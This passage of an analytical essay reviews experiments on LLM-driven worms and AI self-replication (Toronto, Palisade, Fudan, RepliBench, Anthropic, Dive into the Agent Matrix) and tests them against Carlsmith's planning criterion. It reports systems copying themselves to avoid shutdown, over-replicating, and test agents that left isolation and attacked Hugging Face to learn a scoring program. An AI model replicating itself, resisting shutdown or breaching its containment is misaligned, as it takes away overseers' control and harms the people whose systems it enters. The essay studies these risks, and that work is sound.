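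An LLM-driven worm can also use flaws discovered after its release. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm looked up published descriptions of them and took control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the three flaws, the published material included instructions for exploiting them, and the worm found no previously unknown flaws. Still, a worm that reads new announcements could leave owners only a few days to install a patch, whereas WannaCry's victims had two months.

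### The price in speed

The Toronto worm took about five days to spread from one machine to 17, half of the network. That is about four doublings, each taking a little over a day on average, compared with about six seconds for Slammer. The worm was slow because it had to call the model hundreds of times for each machine, to examine the machine and to devise and revise an attack.

A mistake by the researchers suggests that working out the attacks took most of the time. In one run, which they excluded from their results, they accidentally included the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The copies found the passwords, shared them and spread much faster. They could log in to machines, as NotPetya did, instead of working out an attack for each one.

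In the ordinary runs, the worm at first gained machines at a steady rate instead of following the growth equation. One likely reason is that the easy machines fell early. Another is that all the copies in a run shared a pool of GPUs that could handle only about ten requests at once, so new copies added no computing capacity. A worm that captured GPUs as it spread would speed up if the shared pool was the limit, but not if the difficulty of the machines was. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

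### Taking the model along

Most copies of the Toronto worm had no model on their own machine. The worm is designed to install its model wherever it finds a large enough GPU, and copies on other machines are meant to send their queries there. Five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs. In the main runs, though, every copy passed its queries back from machine to machine to the first one, which forwarded them to the researchers' own GPUs. Guan and colleagues argue that defenders could not stop the worm by disabling any one point. The main runs didn't test this, since switching off the first machine would have cut every copy off from the model. Even in the full design, copies without a GPU would stop working if defenders found and disconnected every machine that had one, whereas Slammer's copies didn't depend on other machines in this way.

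The researchers tested installing the model separately, on machines where they had given the worm an administrator's login. The worm set up both the model and a working copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts, or 69%. When it only had to start a copy that used a model elsewhere, it succeeded in 30 of 32. In the main runs, the worm gained control of the five GPU machines in 56 of 108 attempts, or 52%. If the 52% and 69% rates can be multiplied, about 36% of attempts on such a machine would have produced a working copy with its own model.

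A month earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had reported tests of the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Each model had to break into one server with a single easy flaw and install a working open-weight model there, along with the program that lets it act. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs. A larger relative, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, did so in 9 of 47. These counts exclude runs in which the model refused the task. The larger model refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those as failures lowers its rate from 19% to 7%.

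Air and colleagues also tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. These models had no access to their own parameters, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Their results therefore show only how well a more capable model handles the same work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, since both succeeded in 33% of runs, but with so few runs either true rate could be between about 20% and 50%.

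The models in the two studies mostly failed at different stages. Claude Opus 4 took control of Palisade's server in all 36 runs but mostly failed to get the copy working. The Toronto worm usually failed to take control of a machine, but when it succeeded, it copied itself without much trouble. The researchers' choices explain much of this difference. Palisade's server was easy to enter, and the models had to work out the installation themselves. The Toronto machines were harder to enter, but Guan and his co-authors had written special tools for installing copies because their model kept making errors when it tried to do it alone. Neither study shows a model that can both break into a difficult machine and install itself there unaided.

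In one Palisade test, Qwen3.6-27B spread in a chain from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. It used a different flaw at each step, and each new copy launched the next attack. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The copies were quicker than the Toronto worm partly because each knew the next server's address and had only one simple flaw to find. At a success rate of one in three per step, a three-step chain would work about once in 27 tries, so the test shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is reliable. At that success rate, the worm would die out unless each copy attacked more than three suitable servers, on average, before someone removed it.

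### Earlier tests of copying

Models could already manage the installation alone a year earlier. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported tests at Fudan University on 32 AI systems, nearly all built on models from 2024. Each system had to create a separate, running copy of itself on a device it could already access, so it did not have to break in. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials. The number of successes rose with model size, from one in ten trials for a model with 14 billion parameters to seven for one with 123 billion.

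Pan and colleagues describe the successful systems as exploring their surroundings, drawing up a plan and revising it when something went wrong. Their program's prompts had asked the models to plan three steps ahead each time. As in Toronto, the researchers built the planning into the procedure, so the experiment shows that the models could plan when prompted, but not whether they would have done so otherwise.

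The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reached a less alarming conclusion at about the same time. Its RepliBench tests (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divided replication into 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering how a model might obtain resources, obtain a model's parameters, install the model on new computers and stay there. The five leading models tested did well on many parts but posed no credible threat of replicating at the time, although they were improving quickly. The two findings are compatible because the Fudan systems skipped the stages of finding and gaining access to a computer.

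According to Air and colleagues, the best model in RepliBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time. For a worm, though, ten tries may be a fair measure, since many copies can attempt the same thing and only one has to succeed. The institute later reported that its measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

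### Household devices

In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether a worm could run its model on household devices instead of large GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes results that fall short of a worm. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware. In a separate test, a very large open-weight model, GLM-5.2, spread among eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth.

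GLM-5.2 could do the planning, but it takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not run on the devices it reached. It stayed on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. The smaller models could not do the planning, and none completed the sequence without GLM-5.2.

Speed is another obstacle. The researchers ran one model across 15 connected television boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a word or part of a word. If an attack takes several hundred calls to the model, as it did in Toronto, and each call produces a few hundred tokens, the total would be around 100,000 tokens. The 15 boxes would need about three days to produce that many. Anthropic's researchers also expect a copy to take days, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*, and they describe their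 estimates of how fast and far such a worm could spread as rough.

Anthropic also gave new copies records of what earlier copies had done, and their success rate on the tasks rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. A worm that passed on such records could improve from one generation to the next while its model stayed the same. Anthropic expects small models to approach the large one's performance by the end of 2026. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told the news agency AFP, NDTV's source, that nobody had independently verified Anthropic's work.

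### Fixed-logic and LLM-driven worms compared

Judging by these experiments, planning lets a worm attack a wider range of machines and try something else after a failure, but it also makes the worm much slower and requires much more computing power.

| | Fixed-logic worms | LLM-driven worms |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slammer doubled about every 6 seconds and Code Red about every 26 minutes | The Toronto worm doubled in a little over a day; Palisade's copies took about 54 minutes each, with the next address supplied |
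| Range of targets | Only computers open to methods that the author wrote; WannaCry could have infected 1 of the 33 Toronto machines | The Toronto worm controlled 23 of 33 machines, nearly all with different weaknesses |
| Effect of one patch | Stops every copy if the worm relies on one flaw, but not worms that also use stolen passwords | Closes one way in, after which the worm can look for another |
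| Computing needs | Very small; Slammer was 376 bytes long and ran on every victim | A GPU with about 80 gigabytes of memory in the Toronto design, or a connection to a machine that has one |
| Dependence on the author | The author writes every method before release, and the worm can't add any | The author supplies the goal, the program and the tools, and the model writes the attacks and can use newly published flaws |

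The table compares worms that infected real computers with prototypes that ran in laboratories, so the evidence in the two columns isn't equally strong. The figures for LLM-driven worms will also go out of date quickly because they depend on the models of a single year.

### Planted flaws and absent defenders

The researchers had put a weakness in every machine on the Toronto network. On a real network, the worm would also spend time on machines it could not enter. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent as long on each of the others, it would spread roughly ten times more slowly. The Toronto network was also flat, so every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. Companies that divide their networks into separate parts would limit how far any copy could get.

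Palisade's targets were simpler still. Each server stored its operating system login details where an attacker who had broken into the web application could read them, which real applications rarely do. Each also had enough GPU memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the hardest step outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, but they didn't test that step.

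None of the networks had defenders. The Toronto machines had no security software monitoring them, and nobody tried to remove a copy during a run. In the growth equation, a doubling time of 1.25 days corresponds to a K of about 0.55 per day, so owners could stop the worm without patching if they cleaned the average infected machine within about 1.8 days, compared with 8.5 seconds for Slammer. But the typical company takes ten days to notice an intruder, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite.

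Most of those intruders were presumably trying to hide, but the researchers deliberately gave the Toronto worm no means of concealment. Monitoring software could detect it because it reused passwords across machines and made regular connections in a recognisable pattern. A criminal would have no reason to leave out concealment, and a model that can devise attacks could presumably devise ways of hiding too, though no experiment here measured how well.

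Outside commentators have focused on the size of the models. The larger Qwen model is about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer, and would take about 16 minutes to copy across a gigabit office network. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts say that moving so much data would probably look suspicious on a monitored network. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, describes Palisade's test as a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls the result "a worm with a planner attached".

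The objection about size is strong for Palisade's design, which copies the whole model every time. It is weaker for the Toronto design, where only machines with GPUs need the model and the rest receive a much smaller program. Air and colleagues add that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, and those companies also own the GPUs the worm would need. Casanova-Mazet's description is accurate, but it doesn't count against the danger, since the planner let the Toronto worm attack machines that WannaCry could not have.

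### Instructions to replicate

In the main tests, the researchers told the system to spread or to copy itself. The results therefore show what the models can do when asked, but give little evidence about whether a model would start copying itself unprompted. The UK institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, according to Air and colleagues.

In other experiments, systems have tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. In one of the Fudan scenarios, a system working on an unrelated task learned that people intended to shut it down, and in some trials it copied itself first. Air and colleagues also cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had the means. In both cases, the researchers had arranged the pressure and supplied the means. The results are evidence that a planner can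 copy itself as a step towards another goal, as Carlsmith's argument predicts, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

An attacker doesn't need to rely on such an inclination, because he can write the instruction himself. Papernot stressed in The Standard that a human launches the agent, even if the agent then replicates without help. Watkins and Chandrasekaran both think people using AI to speed up familiar attacks are a more pressing problem than AI systems acting on their own. The Toronto worm is an example of the first problem, because its makers chose the objective and wrote the program around the model, which planned how to carry out their instructions.

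## Does a self-copying AI need to plan to cause a catastrophe?

The Toronto worm planned its attacks, but it ran on a closed network where nobody tried to remove it. In the outside world, a population of AI systems would also have to keep control of its computers and survive attempts to remove it. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has studied this possibility since 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to new challenges. They tested four simple agents on 12 relevant tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. But they warned that these tests could not rule out success by the next generation of models.

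In 2024 METR introduced a threat model called rogue replication, which Air and colleagues summarise as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. For a population of these agents to sustain itself, somebody or something has to obtain a copy of a model, find computers that can run it, and pay for those computers or steal them. The copies then have to multiply and keep running when people try to shut them down.

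### Which steps need planning

The AI system may play no part in the first step, getting its parameters out of its developer's computers. Pan and colleagues note that METR's 2023 framework does not require a model to be able to do this. A person can steal the parameters, or start from an open-weight model. With an open-weight model, a fixed instruction to download a file is enough. A few of the agents in Palisade's tests downloaded the parameters unprompted from the public site Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine. Stealing a closed model would be much harder and would presumably take planning, but it has to happen only once, and a human could do the planning.

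Worms have always found computers to infect on their own, but they could use nearly any computer with the right flaw. A capable AI model needs a large GPU or a connection to one. A worm with fixed logic could carry a language model and install it wherever it found enough memory, without planning. But it would reach only the GPU machines whose flaws its author had prepared for, and there might be very few of those.

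A self-copying AI could also rent computers instead of breaking into them. Black and colleagues found that leading models of early 2025 could order machines of the right size from the websites of companies that rent out computers, and could handle cryptocurrency payments. The models failed completely at a test that imitated the identity checks banks require. Current models may do better, but the failure shows that the difficulty lies in passing such checks. Fixed programs can do parts of this too. Companies use ordinary scripts to rent extra machines when demand rises, and a worm with a stolen account could do the same. In 2017 the Adylkuzz malware used EternalBlue, the exploit behind WannaCry, to make other people's computers generate cryptocurrency.

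Whether a population that pays its way will grow depends on its income. Suppose each copy earns w dollars an hour, pays r dollars an hour for its computer and needs c dollars to set up another copy. If the copies spend their whole surplus on new copies, their number n grows according to

dn/dt = ((w − r) ÷ c)·n.

With illustrative earnings of $3 an hour, rent of $2 an hour and a set-up cost of $50, the population grows at a rate of 0.02 per hour and doubles about every 35 hours. If earnings fall to $1.90, they no longer cover the rent and the population shrinks. A copy can follow a rule such as "rent another machine when the balance passes $50" without planning. It would probably need to plan to keep its earnings above the rent, because the copies compete with each other for customers and providers close suspicious accounts. Theft removes the rent, which is one reason to expect a self-copying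 AI to behave like a worm.

Spreading is the easiest step for a program that follows fixed rules. Anthropic expects AI systems that copy themselves between household devices to double roughly once a day at first, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*. At that rate, one copy would become a million in about three weeks, if a million suitable devices existed. Slammer, a worm that followed fixed rules, reached most of its 75,000 victims in ten minutes. Planning doesn't make copying faster, but it can increase the number of machines open to attack.

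Anthropic also warned that nobody could switch off such a population from one central point, as The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports. Even a central switch might not be enough. In 2023 somebody shut down much of Mozi by sending its copies an update, yet the worm has survived without planning because owners neglect their devices. A population facing determined defenders could split into hundreds of cells that share no accounts or passwords, so that catching one would reveal little about the others. Hacker networks and insurgent groups have proved hard to eliminate for similar reasons. A fixed rule could create such cells, but if they all followed the same rules they would share the same methods, and investigators who took one copy apart would learn how to find the rest. Conficker adapted to its defenders only while its creators were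 there to change it.

Planning therefore seems necessary only at the steps where somebody responds, such as when a bank refuses an account or an investigator has worked out the method.

### How much copying ability matters by itself

METR treats self-sustaining populations of agents as a threat in their own right. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that danger arises when an agent's abilities, environment and intent combine, and that tests of copying ability reveal little about the risk. The team, at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gave 21 models a job that did not mention copying. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster of computers with Kubernetes, software for running many copies of a program at once. In the first test, requests piled up and the agent had to restore its service to a healthy state, which it could do by adding copies of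 itself. The researchers counted how often, in ten trials per model, an agent made more copies than the job required.

Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials, so a test of copying ability alone would have given them the same score. But Qwen made 66 copies in total and exceeded the requirement every time, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded it. In the second test, an outside process kept removing copies, and the agent had to keep its service available. Claude made too many copies in nine of those ten trials. A model that limits its copying in one situation may therefore not do so in another, which supports the researchers' emphasis on the environment.

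These agents had a much easier task than a rogue population would. They already had permission to use the cluster and could add copies with a single command. A standard Kubernetes feature does the same by a fixed rule when the load passes a set level. The commercial models ran on their makers' servers, so the agents copied their service but not the model behind it. In the second test, the researchers had set staying available as the goal, so the extra copies are not evidence that an agent wanted to survive for its own sake.

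The study also bears on planning, because the researchers ran some models both with and without a stage of written reasoning. In the first test, Qwen3-32B made too many copies in eight trials with reasoning and in all ten without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model which reasons may be more confident that it has finished, and so stops. In the second test, it made too many copies in seven trials with reasoning and four without. But the paper gives the version with reasoning a lower risk score, 0.70 against 0.85. The 0.85 must be a mistake, because the formula averages the rate of over-copying with a measure of total copies that cannot exceed 1. The version without reasoning had a rate of 40%, so it could score at most 0.70. The evidence doesn't show that reasoning reliably restrains copying or that it encourages it.

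The paper's claim that a threat of shutdown revives copying is also weak. When the researchers forbade the use of the cluster's resources, the model o4-mini copied itself in two of ten trials instead of nine. When they added that it would be shut down if it failed, it copied itself in three, a difference that could easily be chance.

Two systems with the same ability to replicate can pose very different risks. If the worry is that agents will replicate on their own initiative, their inclination to do so matters as much as their ability. A low inclination is less reassuring when a criminal writes the instructions, because ability is then most of what matters.

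A population of agents might also persist without being very dangerous. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay on agents like OpenClaw, points out that a few small text files define such an agent, while a language model that usually runs elsewhere does its reasoning. To reproduce, the agent only has to copy the files, which is far easier than moving a model, but whoever runs the model could cut it off. The author expects such agents to do harm as computer viruses do and to be similarly hard to shut down. The author also thinks evolution could make the problem escalate quickly, but does not consider it a likely existential threat.

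### Replication in company and official rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both identify replication as a key ability in scenarios where people lose control of AI, according to Air and colleagues, but both have given it less weight in their rules over time. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or severe harm to many people, and included existential risk. At first, OpenAI covered replication under a broad heading, Model Autonomy.

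OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split what had been one heading into three. Self-improvement became a Tracked Category, so OpenAI measures it before releases and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. Long-range autonomy and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became Research Categories, which OpenAI commits to studying. It said the threat models for these two were not yet mature enough for them to be tracked.

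The 2025 definition covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep itself going and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm. It does not mention planning, and it applies whether or not someone told the model to do these things. It excludes harm that relies on abilities in the Tracked Categories, one of which is cybersecurity. A system that spread by breaking into computers, like the Toronto worm, would presumably come under cybersecurity, leaving the replication category for systems that get resources by renting, earning or fraud.

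OpenAI tracks only abilities that would allow an outcome nobody could have achieved with the tools of 2021. An AI worm that did no more damage than WannaCry would not meet that criterion, because WannaCry caused that much damage without AI. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threshold is far below an existential catastrophe and not far above the worst case of about $100 billion that Halstead and Righetti estimated for a fixed-logic worm.

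The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is hopeless, especially for autonomous replication. The history of worms partly supports him. Morris did not foresee that his worm would overload the network, and NotPetya's makers apparently did not intend it to shut down a Danish shipping company. But a company also needs something it can measure, and its testers would not know what to look for under a rule against dangers nobody can describe.

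Anthropic made a similar change. Air and colleagues report that its first policy listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger the safeguards of ASL-3, its third AI Safety Level. The 2024 version made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the 2026 version dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds. According to Pan and colleagues, Anthropic had also interpreted METR's idea broadly, combining replication with gathering resources, exploiting software flaws, deceiving people and surviving when no one intervenes. Months after the 2026 revision, Anthropic warned that small models might be able to copy themselves between household devices by the end of the year.

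The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks makers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of losing control of a model, meaning that people could no longer direct it or shut it down. The code lists self-replication as one possible source of that risk, along with deception and power-seeking.

Some published "red lines", meaning things that no AI system should ever be able or allowed to do, concern replication alone. The first red line in the statement that Chinese and Western scientists issued at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024 is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Power-seeking has a separate line, so the rule on copying would apply even to a system that planned nothing. This avoids the problem that worms pose for the planning criterion,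 but the rule is also easy to break. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, published later that year by Pan and colleagues, based its claim on tests in which nobody had tried to stop the copies.

### Planning at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 looked quite different from a worm outbreak. OpenAI was running a hacking test with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR's investigation, published that August, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Breaking into a company to get information about a test is a means to an end, and sharing what they found helped the agents achieve it. The test already had hundreds of agents, so they did not need to copy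 themselves to attack on this scale.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that, according to AI safety experts, the models might have crossed into a category for which OpenAI's own rules required much stricter measures. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and containment because of the incident and early signs that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was by then revising its framework. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. In practice, the category that constrained OpenAI in 2026 was skill at hacking, which a system can use for its own plans or somebody else's.

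### The reply from scope

The simplest reply to the worm counterexample is that Carlsmith meant the planning condition to apply to only one route to catastrophe. His argument is about what will happen if people build capable systems that plan and understand power, so a danger from other kinds of systems does not contradict it. This reply defeats the strong version of the counterexample as an objection to Carlsmith's own argument.

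Carlsmith's estimates of 5%, and later more than 10%, cover only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI systems that plan, not the total risk from AI. His argument also does not support exempting non-planning systems from testing. The planning criterion assumes that only planning systems are dangerous, which does not follow from the claim that planning systems are dangerous.

Someone might defend the criterion by counting more systems as planners. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and aims if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts what it does. Suppose a population of varying programs keeps surviving the filters meant to stop it, as bacteria survive antibiotics. "It will find a way round the next filter" might be an excellent prediction, although no single program has a model of anything. On a purely predictive standard, the population might count as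 a planner and so no longer be a counterexample. But nobody could then tell in advance whether a system was a planner, because the evidence would be its success in evading people. Carlsmith's own standard is narrower, since it also depends on whether what happens inside the system is close enough to planning.

The planning criterion is also too broad in one respect. A program that searched for exploits the way AlphaGo searches for moves would count as a planner, even though it might have no model of people or power. A worm driven by such a program would count as dangerous under the criterion, but Carlsmith's reason for concern would not apply, because without strategic awareness the program could not work out that power would help it.

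### The reply from power

The other main reply is that systems that don't plan can do harm but can't keep power. People who cleaned and patched computers infected by worms usually regained control of them, and no worm has produced a new way to prevent this. The reply is therefore well supported as a claim about keeping power.

The reply works for takeovers, because people could in principle recover control from an AI system, so the system has to keep stopping them. But an existential catastrophe does not require anyone to keep power if the damage is irreversible in itself. If an engineered virus killed everyone, humanity's future would be gone even if the virus then died out.

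Replicators without foresight have done irreversible damage on a planetary scale at least once. *A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, by a theoretical biologist writing as alexwasburne, describes how photosynthetic cells filled the atmosphere with reactive oxygen and killed microbial life on an enormous scale. Surviving microbes either evolved a use for oxygen or hid from it. The photosynthetic cells caused this change without having power over other microbes or having to defend what they did.

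The comparison is imperfect because the change took many millions of years, and nobody was there to notice it or intervene. The cells also altered the air simply by living, whereas a program that spreads through computers affects the physical world only through whatever those computers control. A non-planning AI replicator would need a way to do irreversible harm before people could react. Slammer spread fast enough, but people could repair the damage. The published worst cases for worms also describe recoverable losses, so the power reply has held for software so far, though that could change.

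People could also do the planning. A group that wanted to do irreversible damage could choose the payload, the targets and the release time, and leave the spreading to fixed rules. The catastrophe would then depend on planning, but testers who examined only the AI system would not find it. One could call this human misuse and exclude it from the argument about power-seeking AI, as Carlsmith's scope allows, but the distinction would hardly matter to a regulator deciding whether to permit the system.

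### A replacement criterion

A test for dangerous AI could look for the features that made worms hard to stop instead of planning. A system would count as dangerous if it runs without a person directing it, makes copies that can do the same, and gets around countermeasures by any means, including planning, selection among varying copies, and speed. This is close to OpenAI's 2025 definition of autonomous replication, but it leaves out severe harm and the requirement to acquire resources.

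| System | Runs undirected | Copies itself | Gets round countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slammer | Yes | Yes | Only by spreading before anyone could react |
| Conficker after its creators lost it | Yes | Yes | With old defences only; infections fell by 37% a year in the median country |
| Mozi after the 2023 shutdown | Yes | Yes | Yes, because new devices replaced the lost ones |
| Toronto worm | Yes | Yes | Unknown, because nobody defended the network |
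| Hypothetical worm whose copies vary and pass filters | Yes | Yes | Yes, by selection |
| Hypothetical planner that never copies itself | Yes | No | Possibly |

The criterion improves on the planning criterion because it covers a worm that gets past filters by selection. But Mozi also meets it, and a network of about 12,500 household devices a day is no threat to civilisation. Slammer qualifies too if speed counts as a way round countermeasures. The criterion therefore needs a further condition about how much harm the system could do. Even with that condition, it would leave out planning systems that never copy themselves. Such a system might gain control of money, weapons or people, and this is the kind Carlsmith worries about most. The criterion can supplement the planning criterion, as a test for a different route to catastrophe, but it cannot replace it.

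"Gets round countermeasures" also needs a more exact definition, which can be based on the reproduction number, the average number of new infections each infected computer causes. Suppose this number is 2. If defenders patch 60% of the vulnerable computers, it falls to 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and the worm starts to die out. If the copies then find a new way into half of the patched computers, 70% of the original group is vulnerable, and the number rises to 1.4. By this definition, a system gets round countermeasures if its reproduction number rises back above 1, without help from its makers, after defenders have pushed it below 1.

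The measure does not depend on how the recovery happens, so it avoids disputes about what counts as planning. It also separates cases that look alike from outside. Conficker does not qualify, because it recovered while its creators were updating it and declined after they lost control of it. Mozi is less clear, because its numbers held up as people connected more old devices, but the copies found no new way to infect devices. A stricter version of the measure would count only recoveries that the copies cause.

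Nobody has yet measured whether planning helps a worm that runs a language model recover from its defenders' actions. The experiment would need defenders who patched machines and removed copies while the worm was running, and neither the Toronto nor the Palisade network had them. Researchers would also have to record how each recovery happened, since a worm that retried the same attacks until one worked might recover as well as one that had worked out what its defenders were doing.
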